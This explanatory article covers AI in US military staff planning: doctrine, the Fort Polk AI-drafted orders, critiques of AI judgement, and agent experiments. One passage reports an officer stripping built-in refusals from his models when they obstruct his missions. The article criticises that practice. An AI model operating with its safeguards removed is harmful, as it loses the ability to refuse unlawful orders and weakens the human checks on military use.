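# Human-AI Teaming in Military Staff Planning: AI as Tool, Subordinate, Partner or Supervisor

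## Military staffs, planning and the roles an AI can hold

In human-AI teaming for military staff planning, officers and AI systems in a headquarters share the work of preparing for an operation. They read the order from above, work out what the enemy might do, draft and compare ways to carry out the mission, and write orders for the units that will fight. Officers used to do all of this themselves, with maps, spreadsheets and slides. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can now do part of nearly every one of these tasks. What role such a system should have among the planners is still an open question. Officers could use it as a tool, assign it tasks as they would a subordinate, think problems through with it as a partner, or take direction from it as a superior.

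### The staff and its estimates

A commander has a staff because one person cannot take in everything a decision depends on. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how intelligence shifts by the hour, friendly units change position and strength, terrain and supply limit what is possible, and new decisions keep arriving. Armies divide the work of tracking all this among officers who each follow one part of the situation and pass judgements upward. The staff does the preparation and advises the commander, who makes the decision.

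In 1940, the US Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual* sorted a commander's duties into four groups (personnel, military intelligence, operations and training, supply and evacuation) under a coordinating head, who was a chief of staff in a division and an executive officer in a brigade. Brigade staffs still follow this pattern in their numbering, with the S-1 handling personnel, the S-2 intelligence, the S-3 operations and the S-4 supply. Planners also sort the work by what it contributes to fighting power. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) lists six such "warfighting functions": command and control, intelligence, movement and manoeuvre, fires (artillery and other strikes), protection, and sustainment (supply and support). A functional expert is a member of the planning team who covers one such field.

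Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on large-scale combat operations, notes that some US divisions have more than 580 authorised staff posts, but the cell that plans furthest ahead has only nine. Those nine include planners for manoeuvre, intelligence, fires and sustainment, but none for protection. The cell that refines the plan for the next fight has five, and it relies on planners on loan from other sections, who in exercises often stay with their own section or contribute little. AI might therefore relieve a fairly specific shortage of people who know a field and have time to plan in it.

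Each section contributes a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own field. Under Army doctrine, sections use it to judge whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the force can support the operations planned next. The estimate covers facts, assumptions, the state of friendly units, enemy activity and capabilities, and civilian considerations, and it ends in conclusions and recommendations with their risks.

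In practice, the weak part of a staff estimate is its conclusion. Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues complain in *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* that staffs brief raw data, such as a percentage of combat power or a quantity of fuel, and that commanders frequently leave meetings without what they need to decide. They compare the estimate to a sum. If the facts are two, four and three, the commander needs the nine, and the staff should be ready to show its working when asked. For an engineer, the number of serviceable bridge sections is one such fact. The commander needs the engineer's conclusion that the unit can keep one bridge open but not two, and the recommendation to ask the division for more equipment.

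### Seven steps from mission to order

The military decision-making process, or MDMP, is the US Army's main method for turning a higher headquarters' order into a unit's own order. The names of its seven steps have barely changed since the Department of the Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations*.

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades, a force of several thousand soldiers, to cross a defended river in 72 hours. The Army calls this a wet gap crossing. It is one of the harder operations for a ground force because bridges and rafts are scarce and troops bunch up at the water's edge. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule of thumb, a headquarters can spend a third of the available time on its own planning and leaves the rest for subordinate units to plan, rehearse and move. The brigade staff therefore has 24 hours to produce an order, and its battalions have the remaining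 48. The staff's 24 hours are tight, since Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell in a division, a larger headquarters, needs about two days to go through all seven planning steps.

1. *Receipt of mission.* The division's order arrives. Staff sections collect maps and documents and update their running estimates, while the executive officer draws up a timeline: perhaps seven hours for mission analysis, five for developing options, seven for testing and choosing among them, five for writing. The commander gives initial guidance, including any decision to shorten the process. The main product is a first warning order, a brief notice of the type of operation, its general location and the timeline, so that battalions can begin preparing.

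2. *Mission analysis.* The staff works out what the brigade must do, with what, and under what limits. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, breaks this into eighteen smaller steps. Some tasks are in the order ("specified" tasks, such as crossing by hour 72), and others the staff must infer ("implied" tasks, such as controlling traffic on the approach roads). The intelligence section models what the enemy could do. Out of all this come a problem statement, a mission statement, the commander's intent, planning guidance, the criteria for judging options, and a second warning order.

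3. *Course of action development.* Planners draft different ways of doing the job. The brigade might cross at one site with all its bridging, or at two sites to divide the enemy's fire. The product is a set of courses of action, each complete enough for the staff to test.

4. *Course of action analysis.* Officers wargame each option, playing the brigade's moves against the enemy's likely answers. They come away with a list of weaknesses and a synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what and when. Harrell warns against folding this into the same meeting as development, which divisions often try, because a wargame needs finished options to work on.

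5. *Course of action comparison.* The staff scores the options against the criteria from mission analysis, often in a decision matrix, and produces a recommendation.

6. *Course of action approval.* The commander picks an option, changes it or sends the staff back. A third warning order passes the choice to the battalions.

7. *Orders production.* The staff writes the operation order. According to King (2018), in *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T*, the account of a major with years on brigade staffs, the S-3 builds the base order while the other sections draft annexes on their own fields. He advises putting vital tasks in the base order, since readers may miss them in an annex.

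Units short of time often skip planning steps. In a handbook, the Center for Army Lessons Learned reports that most trainers at the Army's combat training centres think this is the wrong solution and often makes missions less successful. It also reports that early errors cause more trouble as planning goes on. If the intelligence officer (S-2) misjudges where the enemy's artillery is, for example, the mistake carries into each later product. The Center also values planning for the understanding people gain while making the plan, apart from the plan itself. AI that saves time could let a staff keep steps it would otherwise skip, but a staff that receives a finished plan may not learn what it would have learned by writing one.

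Planning also continues after the order goes out. Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1* opens with a division that has lost half its bridging assets mid-crossing. If that happens to the brigade at hour 70, the staff will have minutes to find out what remains, what the division can lend, and whether the chosen option still works. Good running estimates would already contain most of the answers.

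### What an AI can be given to do

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. Given the division's order and a request for a list of tasks, it writes the list and stops, whereas an AI agent keeps working. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes an agent as a model wrapped in "scaffolding": tools it can operate, a memory, and a loop in which it plans its next step. The model alone can explain how to estimate the time a brigade needs to cross a river, but an agent with access to the right databases can look up how many bridge sections are in repair, recalculate the crossing time, correct the engineer's running estimate and repeat the process an hour later. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026)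 gives a scheduled search and an email campaign as simpler, everyday examples.

Several writers have proposed which parts of staff work suit such systems. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, divides a typical Pentagon assignment into five stages: a requirement appears, somebody assigns it, an officer analyses it, the analysis becomes a paper or briefing, and somebody follows it through. He treats every stage as a candidate for automation, but warns that too much automation would weaken officers' critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. Richards and Arrington, writing about operational headquarters, divide the work by function. They would shrink the part of a staff that produces information, starting with the running estimate, and largely preserve the part that coordinates information and takes responsibility for it. Park and colleagues propose a more technical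 design, in which a language model interprets the higher headquarters' plan during mission analysis, alongside software that combines different kinds of battlefield data. Wargaming models suited to each level of command then help with the courses of action. They concede that secrecy makes the maturity of existing military systems hard to judge.

For the river crossing, an AI agent can help at all seven steps. On receipt of the mission, it can compare the new order with the previous one, mark the changes and draft the first warning order. During mission analysis, it can list tasks and constraints with the paragraph each came from, point out where an annex contradicts the main text, and propose enemy courses of action. It can then draft ten crossing plans where the staff would have had time for three. In the wargame, it can play the enemy or keep the record while officers argue. For the comparison,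 it can fill in the decision matrix and show whether the ranking changes when the commander cares more about speed than about losses. It has less to do at the approval step, though it can prepare the briefing and find the evidence behind a disputed figure. It is well suited to orders production, which involves drafting many annexes and making sure they agree with the base order. Once the crossing begins, it can monitor incoming reports for signs that a planning assumption has failed.

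All of this depends on data that the system can access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how AI decision support might help resupply artillery ammunition and plan daily air sorties. It found that access to data was the main obstacle, ahead of software development. Much of the information exists only in individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that the units designed themselves. The brigade's count of working bridge sections may well be in such a file.

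### What US forces have in use

The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, which opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. In May 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee that the portal had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 agents (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). By September it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) put the number of heavy users at around 500,000. These numbers are large for a workforce of about three million, but they measure reach, so a clerk tidying a memo counts the same as an officer drafting a plan.

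ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, joined the portal in August 2026. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among its uses. An OpenAI official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) suggested using it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and draft transport requirements, both ordinary work for an S-4. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, reports that xAI's Grok is also available there. The portal is approved for unclassified work, and officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they do not want OpenAI's models used for combat. A real crossing order would normally be classified, so the brigade staff could use GenAI.mil for training and much of its paperwork but would need something else for the order.

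For operations, the Pentagon relies on other software, mainly the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and operational data on one screen. Stanley said it had more than 50,000 users. CSET describes a demonstration in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That result is about finding and processing targets, and does not necessarily apply to choosing between crossing sites.

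Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, builds on the same foundations. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promises that the network will not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders will still make every decision. The announcement contains no test results, so for now the speed is only what the system is intended to achieve.

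The U.S. Army's own project, Next Generation Command and Control, aims to bring commercial software and data to fighting units. Heininger's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (2025) describes two infantry divisions trying out prototypes. In one of them, at Fort Carson in Colorado, soldiers had trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander then decided whether to order a fire mission. One of the project's managers pointed out that computing power is plentiful at the strategic level and scarce near the front, where a brigade at a riverbank would be. The Army scheduled a division-scale trial at its National Training Center for July 2026, as the step from prototypes to continuous delivery.

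Allied headquarters share some of this software. Stanley's testimony describes the Sky Blue Environment, in which the United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine. It hosts one of the Pentagon's main data platforms, but coordinating assistance is quite different from drafting a brigade's battle plan.

### Roles and relationships

People who discuss AI on a staff often fail to distinguish its role, meaning the work it does, from its relationship to the people around it.

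An AI on a planning staff can be an assistant, a functional expert or a supervisor. An assistant helps officers with parts of their work by searching, summarising, formatting or drafting a paragraph. A functional expert covers a whole field. In the river crossing, it might keep the engineers' running estimate and give their view when the staff compares courses of action. A supervisor runs the planning effort. It sets the timeline, assigns work and checks the results, much as the executive officer does today.

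The four relationships differ in who directs whom. When the AI is a tool, officers ask it for a particular output and decide what to do with that output. When it is a subordinate, they tell it the result they want and the limits, and it works out how to achieve that result. When it is a partner, the work goes back and forth, and either side can raise a problem or dispute an answer. When it is a supervisor, it directs the officers.

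An AI's role does not determine its relationship with the staff officers it works with. If the S-4 tells a logistics AI to find fuel for two crossing sites without using the northern road and to report within the hour, the AI is a functional expert acting as a subordinate. If the S-4 instead works through the problem with the AI, and it objects that the second site will run out of fuel by nightfall, it is the same functional expert acting as a partner. Supervising does not make an AI a superior either, since it could manage the planning timeline and follow up on late products on the executive officer's instructions while remaining that officer's subordinate.

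The table sets out the relationships in their plain forms.

| Relationship | Who sets the task | Who drafts | Who checks | Who decides on the plan | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | An officer, one request at a time | The officer, using the AI's output as material | The officer | The commander | The officer for the product, the commander for the plan |
| Subordinate | An officer, by stating intent and limits | The AI, choosing its own steps | The officer who gave the task | The commander | The officer who gave the task, and the commander |
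| Partner | The officer, though the AI may propose changes to the task | Officer and AI in turns | Each checks the other; the officer has the last word | The commander | The officer for the joint product, the commander for the plan |
| Superior | The AI, within a goal that people have given it | Officers and other AI systems | The AI | The AI, or a commander who approves its choice | A human being, though people disagree about which one |

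Real systems do not always fit one row. The Pentagon calls Agent Network a set of tools, and commanders keep the decision. But its agents scan without being asked and choose which findings to turn into options, which is closer to what a commander expects of an intelligence section than of a search engine. Nichols, who runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, thinks the usual vocabulary is misleading here. He writes that "use" is a verb for tools, and he would have officers command their agents instead.

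## The case for AI as a tool

Supporters of AI as a tool want it to do a staff's labour and leave judgement to people. On this view, an AI may extract tasks from an order, calculate, format and draft, but officers decide what the operation should achieve, where to concentrate the force and which risks to take. American officers who hold this view can present it as applying doctrine they already follow.

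### The commander's work and the staff's work

In the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019), planning ranges from conceptual to detailed. The commander personally leads conceptual planning, which means understanding the situation, deciding how the operation should end and sequencing the operation in broad terms. Detailed planning covers movement tables, fuel consumption, target lists and unit travel times, and commanders leave most of it to the staff.

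The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) draws a similar line between command and control. Command is a commander's lawful authority over subordinates. The Army considers it "more art than science" because it takes judgement and "depends on actions only human beings can perform". Control means regulating forces so that they carry out the commander's intent. The Army considers it more science than art because it relies on facts and measurement. At the river, how many vehicles an hour a bridge can carry is a question of control, and whether to accept heavier losses for an earlier crossing is a question of command. People who see AI as a tool would give it detailed planning and the science of control, and keep it away from the rest.

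Both manuals date from 31 July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and the U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial working list from March, still gives that date for each. The passages that divide up the work do not mention AI. The Army wrote them to separate a commander's role from that of staff officers, so applying them to people and machines extends their original purpose. The extension is natural, but it needs its own argument, because staff officers also exercise judgement and commanders may delegate authority to them. Newer guidance does have the same emphasis. In the foreword to the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, writes that technology will extend the Army's reach but that war remains "a human contest of wills".

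### Three orders at Fort Polk

The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division tried this division of labour at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the brigade's staff, published their account in 2026 with the Modern War Institute at West Point. They summarise planning under ADP 5-0 as "commander driven and staff supported", and they tried to limit AI to the staff's supporting role. The brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, which left its battalions two-thirds of the available time.

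When the division's order arrived, the staff fed it into an AI tool that picked out specified and implied tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines. Officers checked the output and sent the battalions a complete warning order within an hour. A separate tool then drafted the mission analysis, so the operations officer went into the briefing with a structured document instead of a folder of marked-up notes. Officers still had to decide which tasks were essential, which assumptions were reasonable and how serious each risk was.

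Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood at the map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. A transcription tool recorded every word. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order, putting the officers' tactical idea into the Army's standard format. Normally somebody has to take notes, interpret them and write them up, which takes hours and can distort what the commander meant. The captains think the Army should pay most attention to this use of AI.

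Once the scheme existed, AI also drafted warning orders, timelines and synchronisation tables. Any change to a plan means changing all of these, and the captains report that most staffs spend a great deal of effort keeping them consistent. In the fifth use, the executive officer had an AI tool write difficult questions for a coordination meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The captains call this use a staff coach.

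The brigade kept AI out of course of action development. The plans officer built the options by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer. The brigade also did not let AI set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation (the action that accomplishes the mission), authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The captains believe that officers are commissioned to perform these functions and that no commander can pass them to a machine.

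The tools made serious mistakes even on clerical work. They gave units the wrong designations, inverted phase lines (map lines that commanders use to coordinate movement), and got some travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. They also invented plausible names for control measures (boundaries and other markings that regulate where units go) that did not exist in the original order. Section chiefs caught the mistakes because they refused to treat AI output as checked. The captains warn that any one of these errors, in a published order, could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a link-up. That discipline may be hard to keep up, since people who use language models scrutinise the results less and less, according to Wharton research reported by Defense One (2026).

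The captains therefore recommend that a unit name an officer to validate each type of product, keep one authoritative version of each document, and rehearse planning without AI. They stress the rehearsals because their tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that no enemy was trying to disrupt.

The rotation has clear limits as evidence. No similar staff planned from the same orders without AI for comparison. The captains base their claim that they worked faster than most brigades on professional experience. They argue that the real gain was time for the commander and staff to think, but they don't measure that time or report how the plans fared against the training centre's opposing force. They are also judging a method they introduced themselves.

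Their most confident conclusion has the least support. They call AI's secondary role in course of action development the most important finding of the rotation, but the brigade chose that role on principle. The plans officer never asked an AI for a course of action, so the rotation could not show whether an AI's proposals would have been any good.

The errors also complicate the use of doctrine, because time and distance calculations belong to the science of control and the AI got some of them badly wrong. Its reliability evidently does not follow the division between art and science. A better reason for the division may be that people can check work on the science side. An officer with a map and a table of march rates can work out how long a move takes, but has no comparable way to check whether the commander was right to accept a risk.

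### Why judgement should stay with people

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, bases the case for human judgement on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war. Clausewitz thought that nobody could reduce war to calculation. Troop counts leave out courage and the will to fight, no one can predict with certainty how the enemy will react, and much of the information that reaches a headquarters is wrong.

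Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, takes his main historical example from the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had brought management methods from the Ford Motor Company to the Pentagon. Captured ground meant little in this war, so officials came to measure progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and even an honest count would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were. Gallitelli cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success.

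He sees the same mistake in COA-GPT, an experimental Army Research Laboratory system that uses a language model to generate courses of action and then scores them in a simulation. By his account, the main score adds ten points for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain, and subtracts ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. Suppose the brigade at the river has a plan that seizes the far bank, destroys three enemy units and loses two of its own, for a score of 20. A second plan crosses at an unguarded site and seizes the same bank without a fight. Most commanders would much prefer the second plan, but it scores only 10. COA-GPT also reports friendly losses separately, so an attentive commander could spot the problem, but a staff that ranked plans by total score would choose the first plan.

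This is a good argument against crude measures, but a weaker one for keeping AI in particular out of judgement. McNamara's officials counted bodies without any AI, and a human staff can put equally poor criteria into a decision matrix. Gallitelli accepts that planners need numbers to work out how large a force a task requires, and he credits COA-GPT with producing dozens of options in seconds. He objects to choosing an option by its score alone, especially since predictions from past data may fail when an enemy does something new.

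*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, raises a difficulty that better measures would not remove. Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, where he and his colleagues used language models in live campaign planning, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on classified networks. He found them excellent at absorbing guidance, reorganising it and drafting. But he argues that campaigns fail when nobody decides which goals should give way to others, and rarely for lack of information. In his view, a priority is "not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority", so more analysis cannot replace that decision.

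AI can make it easier to avoid deciding what matters most. A staff that asks it for a campaign plan gets evenly weighted objectives and a full list of tasks, so the plan looks finished even though nobody has made that choice. Denzel wants staffs to give the commander several such plans and explain where each one fails.

His own command worked this way. U.S. Forces Japan has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy under different authorities. When the planners used models to define the command's roles, missions and functions, each definition was tidy but distorted some part of the work. New definitions took almost no effort, so the planners produced several and studied where each one failed. They concluded that the command had three distinct roles that no single purpose could cover, and recommended that the commander accept the inconsistency.

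Denzel's planners therefore used AI for the conceptual work that the captains reserved for people. They wanted its drafts so they could find the faults in them. Both accounts treat AI as a tool but differ on which planning steps should use it. Time may explain part of the difference, since a campaign staff has time to discard several drafts and a brigade with 24 hours may not.

### When the tool chooses what planners see

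Denzel also reports that staffs acknowledge that judgement cannot be automated, but then treat a coherent AI recommendation as a decision. This is a problem for the tool view because an AI with no authority can still shape what people decide.

It can do so well before anyone asks for a recommendation. If an AI tool extracts the tasks and limits from the division's order but misses a restriction on a road, the commander may choose a crossing site without knowing about it. Every error on the captains' list was visible on the page, such as a wrong name or a wrong time. A missing restriction is harder to catch, because officers can check every line of a draft and still not see what it lacks. The captains observe that a staff with a structured draft behaves quite differently from one with empty paragraphs. They mean this as praise, but it also shows that the draft influences the staff. Their proposed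 ban also has a gap, because it would stop AI from writing the commander's intent only "without explicit human validation". A tired staff could still approve an AI's version.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* says that decision-based AI gains its power by "structuring human judgment at speed". If that is right, nobody can neatly separate the machine's work from the officer's judgement. This problem will soon affect many more headquarters. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that Next Generation Command and Control was ready by the end of July to spread across the force, with AI applications for units at every level.

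Defenders of the tool view can reply that maps and staff summaries have always shaped decisions in this way. A map of the river may show the roads but not how soft the banks are. An S-2 who briefs three enemy positions has set aside dozens of reports. Nobody concludes that the map or the S-2 commands the brigade. Good commanders compensate by looking for themselves. The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 reprints Field Marshal Wavell's advice to see the ground to correct one's impressions of the map.

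The reply shows that influence is different from authority, and that a commander can accept a selective picture and still be the one who decides. It does not show that "tool" is the right word. Mapmakers leave things out according to conventions that officers learn, whereas a language model may produce a different list from the same order on a second try. As Gallitelli points out, users also cannot readily see how such a system reached its output. A staff summary is a closer comparison, but a subordinate writes it. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* reports that doctrine writers use AI to help prepare manuals, and some of them have compared it to a subordinate. One, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, advised colleagues to treat AI like "a resourceful and motivated young officer", DefenseScoop reported.

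"Tool" accurately describes software that puts a spoken plan into the right format, but it is less accurate for software that determines which parts of an order the staff will notice. A staff using the second kind of software can still keep the rule that only people decide, but the rule gives little protection unless somebody also reads the original order.

### The river crossing with AI as a tool

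Suppose the brigade at the river plans by these rules. In the first hour, an AI tool lists the division's tasks, limits and deadlines, and the executive officer checks the list. The S-3 reads the division's base order without looking at the list and finds a restriction on the northern road that the AI missed. The first warning order includes the restriction.

During mission analysis, the AI drafts the list of facts. The engineer calls the bridge company to confirm them and learns that one more bridge section is in repair than the database shows. The commander writes the intent personally and decides that crossing by hour 72 matters more than holding bridging in reserve.

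From hour 7 to hour 12, the commander, the S-3 and the plans officer work at the map without AI. They develop two plans, one to cross at a single site and one to cross at two. An AI might have offered ten plans, perhaps including a good one that none of them would have thought of. The brigade gives up that possibility for two plans that its officers understand thoroughly.

At hour 12, the plans officer talks through both options aloud, and the AI turns the transcript into a synchronisation matrix for each. It also writes questions for the wargame, including what the brigade will do if artillery destroys the first bridge when only one battalion has crossed. The staff has no answer to that question until the S-3 moves a set of rafts closer to the river. At hour 19, the commander chooses the two-site plan.

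The AI finishes a full draft of the order before hour 20, and named officers check their own parts of it. The engineer recalculates the lead battalion's march time to the river and finds that the AI overestimated it by 45 minutes. The battalion would have reached the river 45 minutes early and waited there within range of the enemy's guns. The engineer corrects the departure time, the S-3 changes the matrix to match, and the commander signs the order at hour 23.

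## The case for AI as a subordinate

When officers planned the crossing with AI tools, they gave the AI one job at a time. Supporters of AI as a subordinate would give an AI agent a whole task, such as keeping the engineers' running estimate up to date for three days. The officer in charge would treat the agent like a new lieutenant, first finding out what it can do and then allowing it more freedom as it proved reliable.

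### Mission command

The US Army already has a doctrine for delegating in this way, called mission command, in which commanders state the intent of an operation and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. *ADP 6-0* (2019) traces the idea to Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena, reformers came to think that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would react faster if they could act on what they saw. Under the method they developed, *Auftragstaktik*, a subordinate commander received a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit. The subordinate worked out the rest, and could depart from earlier instructions when the situation changed. Under the US Army's 1905 regulations, an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate".

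*The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) lists seven principles of the modern doctrine. Commanders and subordinates must be competent, trust one another and share an understanding of the situation. The commander states an intent and issues mission-type orders, subordinates use disciplined initiative to carry them out, and both accept some risk. At the river, the brigade commander's intent might be to have two battalions across by hour 72 so that the division can attack north. A mission-type order gives each battalion its task and the reason for it, but leaves the method open. If a battalion finds an undamaged bridge, disciplined initiative means seizing it without waiting for permission, because that clearly serves the intent. The brigade commander accepts the risk that the battalion has misjudged the situation. Delegating this much is reasonable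 only if the battalion's officers are competent, understand the operation as the commander does, and trust the commander to support them.

Jensen and Major General Kwon, who serves at Army headquarters, think a soldier could give intent to a machine in much the same way. The soldier would state the objective, its purpose, and any limits or preferences. The software could answer with an estimate of whether the force is ready enough to succeed. This works only if the machine shares the soldier's reference points. Officers acquire theirs from wargames, map exercises and the study of past battles, and they write down little of what they learn. Jensen and Kwon therefore want the Army to keep a "living inventory" of such knowledge as data.

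The Prussian argument for giving subordinates freedom only partly fits an agent on a planning staff. Field commanders received freedom because they could see things that headquarters could not. An agent inside the headquarters can read many more reports than the S-2, but it has no better view of the ground. The stronger reason for giving it freedom is that an officer who has to specify every step of a long job saves little time by handing it over.

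### Commanding agents instead of using them

Nichols, the Air Force cyber officer who objects to the verb "use", makes the fullest case for treating AI agents as subordinates. He wants commanders to learn what each agent can do, tailor their intent to those abilities, and build trust by watching how the agent performs when it loses contact with them.

Nichols would qualify agents task by task, because a model can succeed at a job that takes a human expert 30 hours and fail at one that takes ten seconds. He compares this to how military units certify for particular mission tasks and report their readiness. On a brigade staff, an agent might qualify to extract tasks from an order but not to calculate march times, which the AI tools at Fort Polk sometimes got wrong by up to an hour. He thinks officers are well prepared to instruct qualified agents, since they already write orders that say when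 to abort, how much risk to take and when to escalate.

A subordinate should also keep acting on the commander's intent when communications fail. Nichols therefore dislikes agents that depend on a vendor's servers. An enemy can cut the connection, and a contract dispute or policy change can remove the model before any fighting starts. He cites this year's order for federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. He wants units to hold the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some of their models, so that they can inspect and retrain those models and run them on their own machines. Where the enemy might capture the equipment, he would send a small, openly available model that the unit can accept losing.

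Nichols accepts that the comparison with a human subordinate fails on responsibility. A person who receives authority must answer for how they use it, but an AI agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander therefore owns every risk, including those from tasks that agents set for other agents without a human writing them. Nichols sees this as a reason to insist on command, so that "no human can hide behind what their agents did".

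He also points out that a thousand agents may run on the same weights, share the same flaw and fail together, whereas one lieutenant's bad day doesn't affect the others. A unit that controls the weights can at least look for the flaw and correct it in every copy.

Nichols's argument is weaker on refusal. He says a subordinate differs from a tool because it can follow a rule or break it. Yet he removes built-in refusals from his own models when they get in the way of his missions. He would let military engineers do the same if they trained the models on the law of war and officials tested them before release. Those safeguards are sensible, but soldiers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order. An agent stripped of its refusals has lost some of the discretion that, by Nichols's own account, makes it a subordinate.

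His evidence comes from a hobby project in his basement in Maryland, where six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis run dozens of agents that look for underpriced AI hardware. He has directed them by intent since 2023, and reports that he failed at first and improved with practice. He gives no success rate and doesn't compare intent with step-by-step instructions. When the agents fail, he loses some money. He admits that nobody audits him and that "a basement" does not translate to a fight. His experience suggests that one officer can direct agents by intent when failure does little harm, but it doesn't show that a brigade staff could do so under fire.

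Nichols proposes a better test, in which about half a dozen officers would each lead a ten-person agentic unit for a year. Each unit would have a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer and five noncommissioned officers. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. Each would record its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions. These practices matter more than what anyone calls the agents. As Nichols notes, the Army describes its mine-detection dogs as a specialised tool, but still assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

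### Four agents and two students

An experiment at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College comes closer to real staff work. Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student, describe it in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did mission analysis in the usual way, while a team of two students built AI agents on Palantir Vantage, a commercial data platform, to produce a parallel briefing.

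The two students first considered an agent for each warfighting function, then decided three would be enough. They later added a fourth to assemble the briefing. They gave each agent different material to work from.

| Agent | What it received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | All the scenario documents, the commander's guidance and the main Army manuals | Running estimates for each function; tasks, limits, shortages, assumptions and risks |
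| Intelligence | The base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant manuals | Terrain analysis, likely enemy positions, high-value targets, gaps in what the staff knew |
| Combined | The output of the overall and intelligence agents | A timeline, problem statement, mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action |
| Briefing | The finished products only, without the original order | The slides |

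The intelligence agent is the clearest example of an AI functional expert. The team gave it only what an intelligence planner would need, to test whether it could do the job of a specialist the staff lacked. The combined agent did work that the executive officer or the S-3 normally does. The agents ran on models equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their instructions.

The 14 students took about five hours. The other team took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. That is roughly 70 person-hours against 4. Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90 per cent with the graphics-heavy slides excluded. The intelligence section scored only 30 per cent because the agent could describe terrain and enemy positions in words but could not draw the maps. Weist and Kepley judged the AI's problem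 and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Weist and Kepley defined 100 per cent as an exact match with the human products, so the scale measures resemblance and gives no credit for a mission statement that improves on the original. They do not explain how they weighted the parts, mention an independent scorer, or report whether the students' own analysis was correct. Each side produced only one briefing, so a stronger or weaker group of 14 could have changed the result.

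The times are also approximate. The hours listed for the 14 students add up to five and a half, and the AI team's two hours include no separate period for checking, which Weist and Kepley consider essential. If all 14 students had spent an hour checking the agents' briefing, the total would have been 18 person-hours, plus the time needed to draw the maps. The saving would probably still be large, though smaller than the difference between 70 and 4 person-hours.

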